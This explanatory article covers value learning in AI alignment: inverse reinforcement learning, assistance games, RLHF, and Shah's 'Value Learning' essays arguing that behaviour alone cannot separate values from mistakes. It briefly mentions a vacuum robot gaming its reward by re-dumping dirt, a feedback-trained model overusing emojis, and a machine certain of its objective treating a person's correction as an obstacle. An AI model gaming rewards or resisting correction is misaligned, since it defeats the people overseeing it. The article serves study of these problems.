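# How arguments against value learning became standard reading in AI alignment

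## Learning values from behaviour, and the essays that argued against it

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, choices or words. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed one method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers people's aims from their actions. In late 2018 and early 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published a series of essays, *Value Learning*. The first part collected arguments that no machine can reliably recover everything people value by watching what they do. Some of those essays later became teaching material for newcomers to the field.

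### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions. Engineers use it to specify the goal of an agent, meaning a robot or program that acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives scores and gradually learns behaviour that earns a high total, so the result depends on someone having written the right rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a wrong rule, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Most tasks are harder to score than cleaning a floor. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, a roboticist who spent a day a week at the self-driving car company Waymo for six years, gives the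 examples of defining passenger comfort and listing the occasions when a car should cross a double line even though the law forbids it.

An IRL algorithm infers the reward function that best explains an agent's observed behaviour, rather than taking one from the designer. Suppose a machine observes a commuter who cares only about money and time. She can take a train that costs £5 and takes 20 minutes, or a bus that costs £2 and takes 40. The train costs £3 more and saves 20 minutes, so it is the better choice if she values a minute at more than 15 pence. If she takes the train, a machine that assumes she chooses well can rule out every reward function in which a minute of her time is worth less than 15 pence.

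Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so many IRL algorithms assume some noise. In a common version, people pick each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The machine might compare two hypotheses about the commuter, that she values a minute at 20 pence or at 10. At 20 pence, the train costs her £9 in money and time together and the bus £10. At 10 pence, the train costs £7 and the bus £6. With values counted in pounds, the formula gives the train a probability of about 0.73 on the 20-pence hypothesis and 0.27 on the other. If the machine starts with even odds, seeing her take the train once moves them to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of 20 pence, and seeing her take it five times in a row moves them to about 148 to 1.

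Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form. The algorithm starts with a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each state from any other by a given action. Only the reward function R is missing. From observed pairs of states s and actions a, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

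Here P(R) is the prior probability of reward function R, and each factor in the product is the probability that someone with that reward function would take the observed action in that state. All of the method's assumptions about psychology are in those factors. Computing them requires a theory of how people's wants lead to their actions, and the usual theory is that people act optimally, apart from some noise.

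The commuter's train rides also fit a reward function on which she is indifferent to time and likes reading on trains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions will generally be consistent with the same behaviour, and that several early algorithms used a rule of thumb to select one. The commuter may also be mistaken about her options. If a new express bus takes 15 minutes and she has never heard of it, a machine that assumes she knows the timetable will infer that she dislikes buses. More mornings of data will only make that wrong answer look more certain. The essays in the opening part of *Value Learning* are mostly about errors of this kind.

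### Assistance games and human feedback

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a different objection to plain IRL, which was that a robot observing its owner's mornings could end up wanting coffee itself, when it should learn only that its owner wants coffee. They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now better known as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to act informatively, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that this is why the model is called "cooperative". In one example from the 2016 CIRL paper, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would, working alone,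 make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot with no prior leaning would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, so the person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4. Standard IRL can't account for such teaching, because it assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there.

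Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a language model produces several answers to a question and people mark the ones they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. IRL would study the commuter's journeys, whereas RLHF would show her proposed routes and ask which she likes better. Dragan describes how the field has generally moved from writing reward functions by hand to learning them from people, with robots and later with language models, but does not regard the problem as solved. For instance, if people like an occasional emoji, a model trained hard on their feedback may start putting emojis in everything.

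### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Narrow value learning is learning what people want in a limited domain or for a particular task, such as planning the commuter's trip to work. Ambitious value learning is inferring a complete account of human values, good enough for a powerful AI to optimise without further correction. For the commuter, that account would cover her family, her health, the sort of city she would like to live in, and how she would trade these against each other in situations she has never faced. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrates the gap in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, where he argues that a simple model of human error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

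The two also differ in what counts as success. Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that much IRL research aims at imitation, and an imitator can at best match the person it copies. The ambitious version is supposed to do better than that person by finding out what people care about and pursuing it more capably than they can. An objection to the ambitious version therefore may not apply to the narrow one, since a route planner that has learned a few of the commuter's mistakes can still get her to work.

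Researchers aimed this high because many of them pictured an advanced AI as a machine that contains an explicit utility function (for this purpose, the same thing as a reward function) and takes whatever action has the highest expected score. Shah adopts this picture as a working assumption and mentions the usual supports for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The other supports are AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfectly capable agent, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained to get the largest possible sum of rewards.

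If an advanced AI will optimise an objective without limit, that objective is the part that matters most for safety. Greater capability would only make the machine better at pursuing a slightly wrong objective. Few people think that anyone could write human values down without error, but machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The obvious next idea was to have the machine learn its objective from human behaviour, and it had to learn all of it because its optimisation would have no limit. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, Garriga Alonso (2019) called this the "traditional" agenda of AI safety, and almost the only way to solve the problem for anyone who expects AI to have long-term goals.

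The general idea was some years old by then. The *Value Learning* page on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the field, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value." Dewey suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single one fixed in advance. Nick Bostrom then discussed value learning at length in his book *Superintelligence*.

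Shah presented ambitious value learning as an answer only to the "specification problem", which is to define the behaviour we would want. The approach may assume unlimited computing power and data. The data could even include records of what a person does when placed in any simulated situation, with false memories of having got there. These assumptions remove many practical worries, including the danger that a machine acts on a utility function it has only half learned. They also make any remaining obstacle more serious, since more data or faster computers would not remove it.

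### The Value Learning sequence

When the essays appeared, Shah belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* introduces Shah as a fifth-year PhD student working with Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Those are three of the four people who wrote the assistance-game paper, so the best-known collection of arguments against ambitious value learning came from the group that had done much to develop IRL.

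Shah published the sequence *Value Learning* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The preface appeared on 30 October 2018 and the conclusion on 3 February 2019. The contents page describes the sequence as "investigating the feasibility of one approach to AI alignment". The first part was closer to an edited collection than to new research. Shah meant it to combine the best public writing on ambitious value learning into one account that would give researchers a quick reference and teach the ideas to readers who knew a little machine learning.

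Shah wrote the first and last of the six essays in that first part, ending with *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. The four in between were older pieces by other people, and Shah introduced each with a short note on how it fitted in. They were Christiano's essay, one by Stuart Armstrong on inferring values and irrationality together, and two on the problem of having a wrong model of people. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* treats this as a general problem in statistics, and the other, by Steinhardt and Owain Evans, applies it to IRL.

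| Date in the sequence | Essay | Author | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2018 | *What is ambitious value learning?* | Shah | Written for the sequence |
| 3 November 2018 | *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Christiano | Repost |
| 5 November 2018 | *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* | Armstrong | Repost, first published October 2017 |
| 7 November 2018 | *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* | Steinhardt | Repost |
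| 9 November 2018 | *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Steinhardt and Evans | Repost |
| 11 November 2018 | *Future directions for ambitious value learning* | Shah | Written for the sequence |

The arguments that people date to 2018 are mostly older. Steinhardt and Evans mention "a self-driving car in 2016" and use polling on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as an example, which dates their essay to 2016 or soon after. Some of these writers also saw promise in learning values from behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans call IRL "a promising route to consider" before listing its pitfalls, and Christiano says much the same of goal inference in general before explaining what it lacks.

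Shah was franker about the collection's direction in a comment under the first essay, announcing a plan to argue that ambitious value learning is hard to achieve and "probably not what we should be aiming for". Shah then added a correction, saying that the sequence would carry other people's posts, which argued for that claim or for weaker versions of it. The first part was therefore a case against ambitious value learning, assembled by someone who agreed with it. Shah did not extend this position to every use of IRL.

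The remaining two parts discuss what to do instead. The second, which began on 1 December 2018, has four essays on whether an advanced AI needs to maximise a utility function. The third, which began on 10 January 2019, covers narrow value learning, including how people and machines might interact, how a machine might stay uncertain about its reward, and how it might follow human norms. Christiano wrote one essay in the third part, on the difference between ambitious and narrow value learning. Not counting the preface, twelve of the eighteen essays are outside the first part. A reader given only the first part, as Garriga Alonso's group was ten days after the conclusion appeared, would see the objections without most of the alternatives. An introductory course on AI safety later released only one of the essays, Christiano's, as an audio episode.

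### An explanation for newcomers

Shah summarises the first part by saying that a machine must identify and allow for people's mistakes to do better than they do, and that it cannot infer both their mistakes and their values from behaviour without additional assumptions. Newcomers to alignment often learn a shorter version, that researchers set IRL aside because values cannot be separated from mistakes. This version omits the condition "without additional assumptions". It also turns a claim about what a machine can infer into a historical claim about why researchers stopped working on IRL, which could be false even if the claim about inference is correct.

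Whether the history is right, and how far the assigned readings made it the accepted one, depends on why IRL declined. Some people think the argument was decisive, and that researchers gave up on IRL once they understood it. Others regard the objection as a research problem that better models of human error might partly or fully solve. A third possibility is that other methods, especially RLHF, worked better, and that IRL would have lost its place even without the essays.

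## The case against ambitious value learning, as the assigned essays make it

Shah's summary of the first part of *Value Learning* combines Armstrong's argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* with one by Christiano. If a machine cannot learn people's mistakes from their behaviour, programmers have to supply a model of those mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe how a slightly wrong model can lead a machine to infer the wrong values with confidence.

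### Why the machine needs a model of mistakes

Christiano praises the approach before criticising it. A system would observe what its user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. He argues that researchers can build such systems now, that people already have uses for them, and that progress on them would show whether the ability to control AI was keeping up with the ability to build it. He calls this "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem". That line is easy to mistake for his conclusion, but it comes before his objection. The web page for the essay's audio version, which was released for an introductory course, reprints only the opening and stops at that line.

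To separate his worry from practical obstacles, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. He thinks it would still be very tough if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

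For the commuter who chooses between train and bus, the table would cover every possible morning. It might show that she misses the 8:05 train about twice a week because she is reading the news. A machine with the table can predict those mornings and imitate her by missing the same trains, but to help her it has to know whether missing the train was a mistake. She may want to be on time but lose track of the clock, in which case a warning at 7:50 would help, or she may value the quiet ten minutes more than the earlier train, in which case a warning would be a nuisance. The table also includes how she would react to a warning, but irritation would fit both explanations.

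Machine learning normally treats the more accurate model as the better one. By that standard, the best possible result is a perfect imitation of the person, including her errors. To improve on her, the machine needs a model of her errors, which determines which parts of her behaviour it should keep and which it should drop. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

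In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah gives a reason not to settle for imitation: if the safe methods cannot exceed human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that can.

When Christiano wrote, error models treated mistakes as little more than random noise. He objects that people are not rational agents with noise added. Evolution produced the processes behind their decisions by selecting for reproduction, so a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to recover. He doubts that listing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might supply an answer, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question was badly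 defined.

The point about accuracy is hard to dispute, since two models that predict the same behaviour are equally accurate, however differently they divide it into aims and errors. The claim that nobody will find a good error model by other means is a judgement about how hard the research would be. Christiano also allows that IRL in narrow domains might be a building block for a solution to the whole problem.

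### Cake and salad

Shah's introduction to the next essay suggests an obvious way round the difficulty, which is to learn the errors and the values together from the same data. A single repeated choice is enough to show the trouble with this. Suppose someone picks cake over salad 7 times in 10. Let r be how much more they value cake than salad, so that r is negative if they prefer salad, and let β measure how strongly their choices follow their values. The noisy-choice formula behind many IRL algorithms then gives

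P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βr))

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives βr = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The data determine only the product of β and r. With β = 1 and r = 0.85, the person prefers cake and picks the wrong dish three times in ten. With β = −1 and r = −0.85, the person prefers salad and picks the wrong dish seven times in ten. Both settings give any particular run of seven cakes and three salads the same probability, about 0.0022, so under Bayes' rule observing that run does not change the odds between them, and neither would observing ten thousand more lunches. Yet a machine that acts on r = 0.85 will serve cake every day, and one that acts on r = −0.85 will serve salad.

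If we assume that β is positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose what they value more, we can conclude that the person prefers cake. The common IRL algorithms all rely on this assumption, which Christiano calls "a bias towards better actions". We can't confirm the assumption from the lunches, because they fit just as well without it.

Watching the person in more varied situations helps only if the machine already assumes something about another of their values. If they buy less cake when its price goes up, that is evidence for a positive β only if the machine assumes they would rather keep their money. Someone who wanted to get rid of money, but systematically failed to, would cut back on cake in the same way.

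### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents the person's values with scores between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which represents all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a rule giving the person's action in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed person if p(R) = π. They work with policies that involve no chance, but they note in a footnote that the setting can also represent pseudo-random ones, so it covers choices like those at the lunch counter.

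As in Christiano's problem, the machine knows the policy π completely, so it has nothing left to learn from observation. The first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

Some compatible pairs are very easy to construct from the policy alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Suppose the commuter takes the train on dry days and the bus on wet ones.

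We can model her as fully rational with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. On a dry day the train scores 1 and the bus 0, and on a wet day the scores are reversed. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring action reproduces her behaviour exactly. We can model her as indifferent with a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards and returns π. We can model her as anti-rational by negating both the rational planner and R_π. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so it treats every score as if its sign were reversed. The two minus signs cancel, and the behaviour is again the same.

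This last trick works on any compatible pair, including the true one. If p and R correctly describe the commuter, −p and −R predict all her actions equally well.

| Planner | Reward function | Account of the commuter | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R_π | She never makes a mistake | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
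| Anti-rational | −R_π | Everything she does is a mistake | Prevent whatever she would have chosen |
| Negative of her true planner | Negative of her true reward | She pursues the opposite of her real aims, and badly | Work against everything she values |

The rational pair leads back to imitation, which Christiano said would be the result of perfect accuracy. The last row generalizes the β = −1 case in the cake example.

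IRL researchers already knew of other ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. A machine may also be unable to tell why someone took a particular route, but if the person acts optimally, it can find out by watching them in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this remedy fails when the person may be irrational, since the full policy already covers every situation. In Bayesian terms, the probability of someone's behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners:

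P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Nobody can calculate this without first deciding how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

They also consider whether a machine that did not know R could still act cautiously. Regret is the difference between the best result possible under a reward function and the result a policy achieves. Using a theorem Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, they show that for any policy, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. In the cake example, a machine that always serves cake loses nothing if r = 0.85 and loses 0.85 a meal if r = −0.85. Flipping a coin reduces the worst case to an average of about 0.42, and no strategy has a lower worst case. In general, a policy's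 regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results, so one of them must be at least half of that difference. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than this bound.

Armstrong's essay illustrates the problem using an agent with no hidden psychology. The agent can press a left or a right button. It starts with the left and changes to the other button whenever an outside observer presses a separate switch. That is its complete program, but the program doesn't determine what the agent wants. The switch could be something like coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants left presses, or it could free an agent that wants right presses from an annoying obligation. The agent could also be rational throughout, with the switch changing which button it enjoys. The switch stands for anything that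 alters people's behaviour from outside. A milder example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix is a machine that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product.

### Does preferring simple explanations help?

Any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many scientific theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple theories to contrived ones. Machine learning has similar techniques, called regularisation. A planner that returns the same policy for every reward looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out. Armstrong writes that he initially thought such a preference might help.

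He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with the commuter's behaviour takes a million bits to write down. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so a program for the policy needs those million bits and one short instruction. Another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turns the policy into a degenerate pair. If the added instructions take 200 bits in all, no degenerate pair is more than 200 bits longer than the simplest pair. A planner that looks contrived therefore takes few extra bits to describe once the behaviour has been described. The negative of the true pair also takes few extra bits, because it adds only two minus signs.

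Armstrong and Mindermann prove both statements on the condition that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express the conversions briefly. They need this condition because program length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had the one-character program "0" and every other pair needed an enormously long program. "Reasonable" has no generally accepted definition, although ordinary programming languages seem to qualify here.

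Their title makes a stronger claim than these propositions support. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the true pair is more complex than they are. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so if the true pair were the simplest by 200 bits, Occam's razor would select it over the degenerate ones with near certainty. The result about signs holds up better. The true pair and its negative may differ by a few bits, and the prior would then favour the shorter one, by 1,024 to 1 if the gap were ten bits. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter, and which one is shorter may depend on details of the programming language.

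The wider conclusion holds only if the true pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They say they cannot easily formalise what a "reasonable" description of a person is, and that anyone who could would probably have solved the problem already.

They first point to how much detail such a description needs. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how large this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why it differs between them. The true pair is therefore complex. But the policy is complex too, since it contains everything the person would do in every situation, so what matters is how complex the pair is compared with the policy.

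Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that judgements about which behaviour is mistaken contain information that is not in the behaviour. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break the standard rules of decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their own values. If a reasonable description depends on who is judging, and when, it needs extra bits to record that. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. They call this failure indicative but not a proof.

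The conjecture may be right, but it could plausibly fail if something like a planner and a reward function really does produce human behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour might then contain both of them. In that case, specifying the true pair would take little or no more code than specifying the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Nothing in the proved part rules this out.

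The reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, show a similar unease. One referee thought that the theorem about unknown rewards added little to Everitt's, and considered the failure of simplicity the main new contribution. The referee also complained that the submitted version relied on a strong and unjustified assumption about the complexity of human bias, but found the reply convincing and raised the score. Another referee objected that the paper made strong claims with few facts behind them, and said that researchers already knew about the ambiguity and that existing techniques still produced "close enough performances".

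Armstrong and Mindermann also try other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, since each degenerate pair keeps one of the two very simple. Requiring them to be equally complex would exclude the standard examples, but someone could build new ones that split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required. The proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and in the note introducing Armstrong's essay, Shah treats it as suggesting, but not establishing, that ordinary regularisation would fail too.

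### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often infer what someone else wants and agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. The two call these normative assumptions because they concern which aims are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. A small example is the assumption that β is positive.

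An appendix to the paper shows what a different sort of assumption could look like. A poker player holds a full house, and her opponent can beat it only with four tens. The odds are heavily against his having them, but he has been betting very confidently. If she wants money and judges by the odds, she stays in, expecting to win. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges by his confidence, she also stays in, expecting to lose. The same action therefore fits two opposite reward functions. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might still tell them apart by finding out whether she calculates the odds or reads his behaviour. But they would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent the opponent, so they would have to interpret her brain instead of her behaviour.

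A long exchange under Armstrong's essay is mainly about how much has to be assumed. A reader describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and using it to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argues that this one observation is enough to discard an anti-rational account of his values, and that further obvious checks would discard many more bad candidates. Armstrong replies that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the true one, and adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the true reward function by hand. By the end they agree that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions. The reader still thinks such constraints might be enough for a safe result, while Armstrong wants to see them written out before he has any confidence in them. The theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement,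 because it applies only to a machine with no such constraints.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

If programmers give the machine a model of human error, it can begin to separate values from mistakes, but its conclusions then depend on that model being right. Steinhardt calls a statistical model well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process behind the data, and misspecified if no setting does. If the model is well specified and some technical conditions hold, the best-predicting parameters approach the true ones as data accumulate, but a misspecified model may have no true parameters to approach. More data fixes overfitting, where a model fits the noise in a small sample, but it doesn't fix misspecification. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve will have the wrong slope elsewhere, however many points are used to fit it.

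Estimates of hidden quantities such as preferences are especially prone to error, because nobody can check them directly. Steinhardt's example is a model of customers choosing drinks. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data omit the temperature, the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather. The variable labelled "the utility function" in the model may then differ from the customer's actual utility function.

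Steinhardt and Evans list several ways inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can go wrong. A machine can be wrong about what people can do, what they know, and what they are working towards. For example, if someone keeps forgetting a password, the machine may infer that they intend to keep resetting it. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, labeling the blow as an action in the software presupposes an answer to whether reflexes reveal values.

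The most detailed case is a simulation of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whenever she does it, and finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. Alice does it on the ninth. Steinhardt and Evans compared what two models inferred from her behaviour. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she did not care enough about the paper to justify the work. The other allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present extra weight, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

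A simplified version of discounting shows how a person who cares can behave like this. Suppose the finished paper is worth R = 3 to Alice, the effort of working counts as 1, and she values everything after today at half. Working today is worth half of 3, minus the full effort of 1, or 0.5. Working tomorrow is worth half of 3 − 1, or 1. She therefore plans to work tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same calculation. On the last day, not working is worth 0, so she works. For eight days, a machine that models her as rational has evidence that R is below 1, when it is actually 3.

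When Alice finally did the work in the simulation, the first model's estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The model omitted one well-known human tendency, so it could explain the whole sequence only as the choices of a very erratic person, and it learned almost nothing from nine days of data about what she wanted. Adding the tendency to the model largely fixed this case. The simulation shows that one omission can cause this failure, but not how often it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* later examined how much such errors matter in general.

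The usual test of a model, whether it predicts well, may not reveal the problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but might score lower than the first if it had a few small errors about how the plan works. If a short cut to the goal then appeared, the first model, despite its higher score, would predict that the person would ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to reply that details of how people work would show what they are working for, but they recall that language models built on grammatical structure did not outperform models that treated text as a plain sequence of words, as researchers had once expected them to.

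Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations. This would catch the error about the short cut, but it would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker whom Steinhardt and Evans describe. Bob would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations, but most people would hesitate to say that he values it, because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not find someone's true values even with unlimited data of this kind. Their essay starts from practical modelling errors, but this conclusion is much like that of Armstrong's theorem.

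Steinhardt and Evans report that various authors have suggested treating the choices people make after enough reflection as a reliable sign of their true values, and they point to proposals by Christiano. In the cake example, suppose the same person sometimes orders lunch the evening before, and then chooses salad 8 times in 10. If the machine assumes that evening orders follow the person's values with β = 1, it gets r = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, meaning that the person prefers salad. The choices at the counter, where cake wins 7 times in 10, then imply a β of about −0.61. A machine that had assumed a positive β at the counter would have concluded that the person prefers cake, and more lunches would only have made it more certain. But the machine can't tell from the orders alone which set to trust. Perhaps the evening orders reflect guilt, and the person really likes cake. Steinhardt and Evans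 say that turning the idea of reflection into safe, practical algorithms remains challenging.

Some of their other worries are about data. Learning someone's long-term plans requires a long record of that person, but internet companies mostly have short records of many people. For example, if support for a candidate rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, 2 per cent of people may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Shah points out in the introduction to Steinhardt and Evans's essay that a machine that had the entire human policy would not face problems of this sort. These problems make IRL harder in practice, but they add little to the argument that ambitious value learning would fail even with perfect data.

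### Whether the essays reject IRL

Together the essays make a strong case against one plan, in which a machine infers people's values from a record of their behaviour, with no assumptions about how people err, and then optimises those values without correction. There is a proof that behaviour alone does not determine values, and hardly anyone could dispute it. The argument that a preference for simplicity does not rescue the plan is part proof and part conjecture. The claim that people will not be able to write down a good enough model of human error rests on examples and judgements of difficulty, and none of the essays tries to show that writing one is impossible.

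The theorem also applies to much more than IRL, because a policy covers everything a person might do, including answering questions and rating a chatbot's outputs. Someone who prefers answer A but clicks on answer B poses the same problem as someone who prefers salad but takes cake. RLHF avoids the problem by assuming that people mostly click on what they prefer, which again means a positive β. So if the theorem were a sufficient reason to give up IRL, it would also be a reason to give up RLHF.

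None of these writers recommends giving up IRL. Christiano ends by advising people who study it for AI control to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from. He also asks for more theoretical work, which might identify other approaches. Steinhardt and Evans hope that researchers who know the pitfalls will anticipate them. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result "is no reason for despair", and hope that minimal assumptions, with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest. They cite as a promising first attempt an experiment that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

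Armstrong's essay comes closest to rejecting the approach. Its last sentence, which has not been changed, is "So it seems IRL must fail." In the comments, the reader who had brought up the sandwich took this to mean that Armstrong wanted to throw out IRL. Armstrong replied that the post was old and that he wanted to make IRL work. He said he had found an impossibility result and was now trying to get around it, and he linked to a June 2019 research agenda for working out the missing assumptions.

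## The case for continuing: assistance games and learned models of human error

The agenda that Armstrong linked to, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function* (2019), starts from his own theorem. If behaviour does not determine values, the missing information has to come from somewhere else, and Armstrong proposed looking for it in people's mental models of the world. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison within such a model between two situations that differ in only a few respects. The commuter might wince at the thought of walking into a meeting ten minutes late and prefer a morning in which she caught the 8:05. Armstrong's normative assumption is that this judgement counts as evidence of what she values.

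The rest of the agenda describes how to combine many such fragments into one utility function. Researchers would collect them, extend them to situations the person has never compared, weight them, and resolve conflicts between them, partly based on what the person wants to want. Armstrong hoped the result would be adequate but did not expect it to be uniquely correct. Nobody knows how to find these mental models in a brain, and the poker example suggests that doing so would take a lot of interpretation. Even so, the agenda is still a plan for ambitious value learning.

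Other researchers who kept working on the subject also accepted that a machine needs assumptions about people. They tried to find out which assumptions are enough and how much small errors in them matter. Much of this work came from Berkeley, where Russell and Dragan taught.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

Russell, who later presented the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, the machine assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and revises those probabilities for as long as it works with the person. Unlike in ambitious value learning, it never stops learning and starts optimising without limit.

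The earlier example of the commuter's ticket shows why an uncertain machine would ask questions. After one train ride, the machine still assigns a 27 per cent probability to her valuing a minute at only 10 pence, in which case the bus is better for her by £1. Booking the train therefore has an expected loss of 27 pence compared with always choosing correctly. If answering a question takes attention worth 5 pence to her, and she answers accurately, the machine should ask. After five train rides the expected loss is about 0.7 pence, so the machine should book the train without asking.

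Corrections work the same way. If she cancels the ticket, that is evidence about her reward function, which is also the machine's, so the machine has a reason to let her cancel. A machine that was certain of its objective would learn nothing from the cancellation and might treat it as an obstacle.

All of these probabilities depend on a model of how she behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal. The machine's uncertainty protects the commuter only while it still gives the truth a reasonable probability. In the express bus example, where she has never heard of the bus, the machine soon becomes so confident that she dislikes buses that it doesn't ask her, although one question would have revealed the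 mistake.

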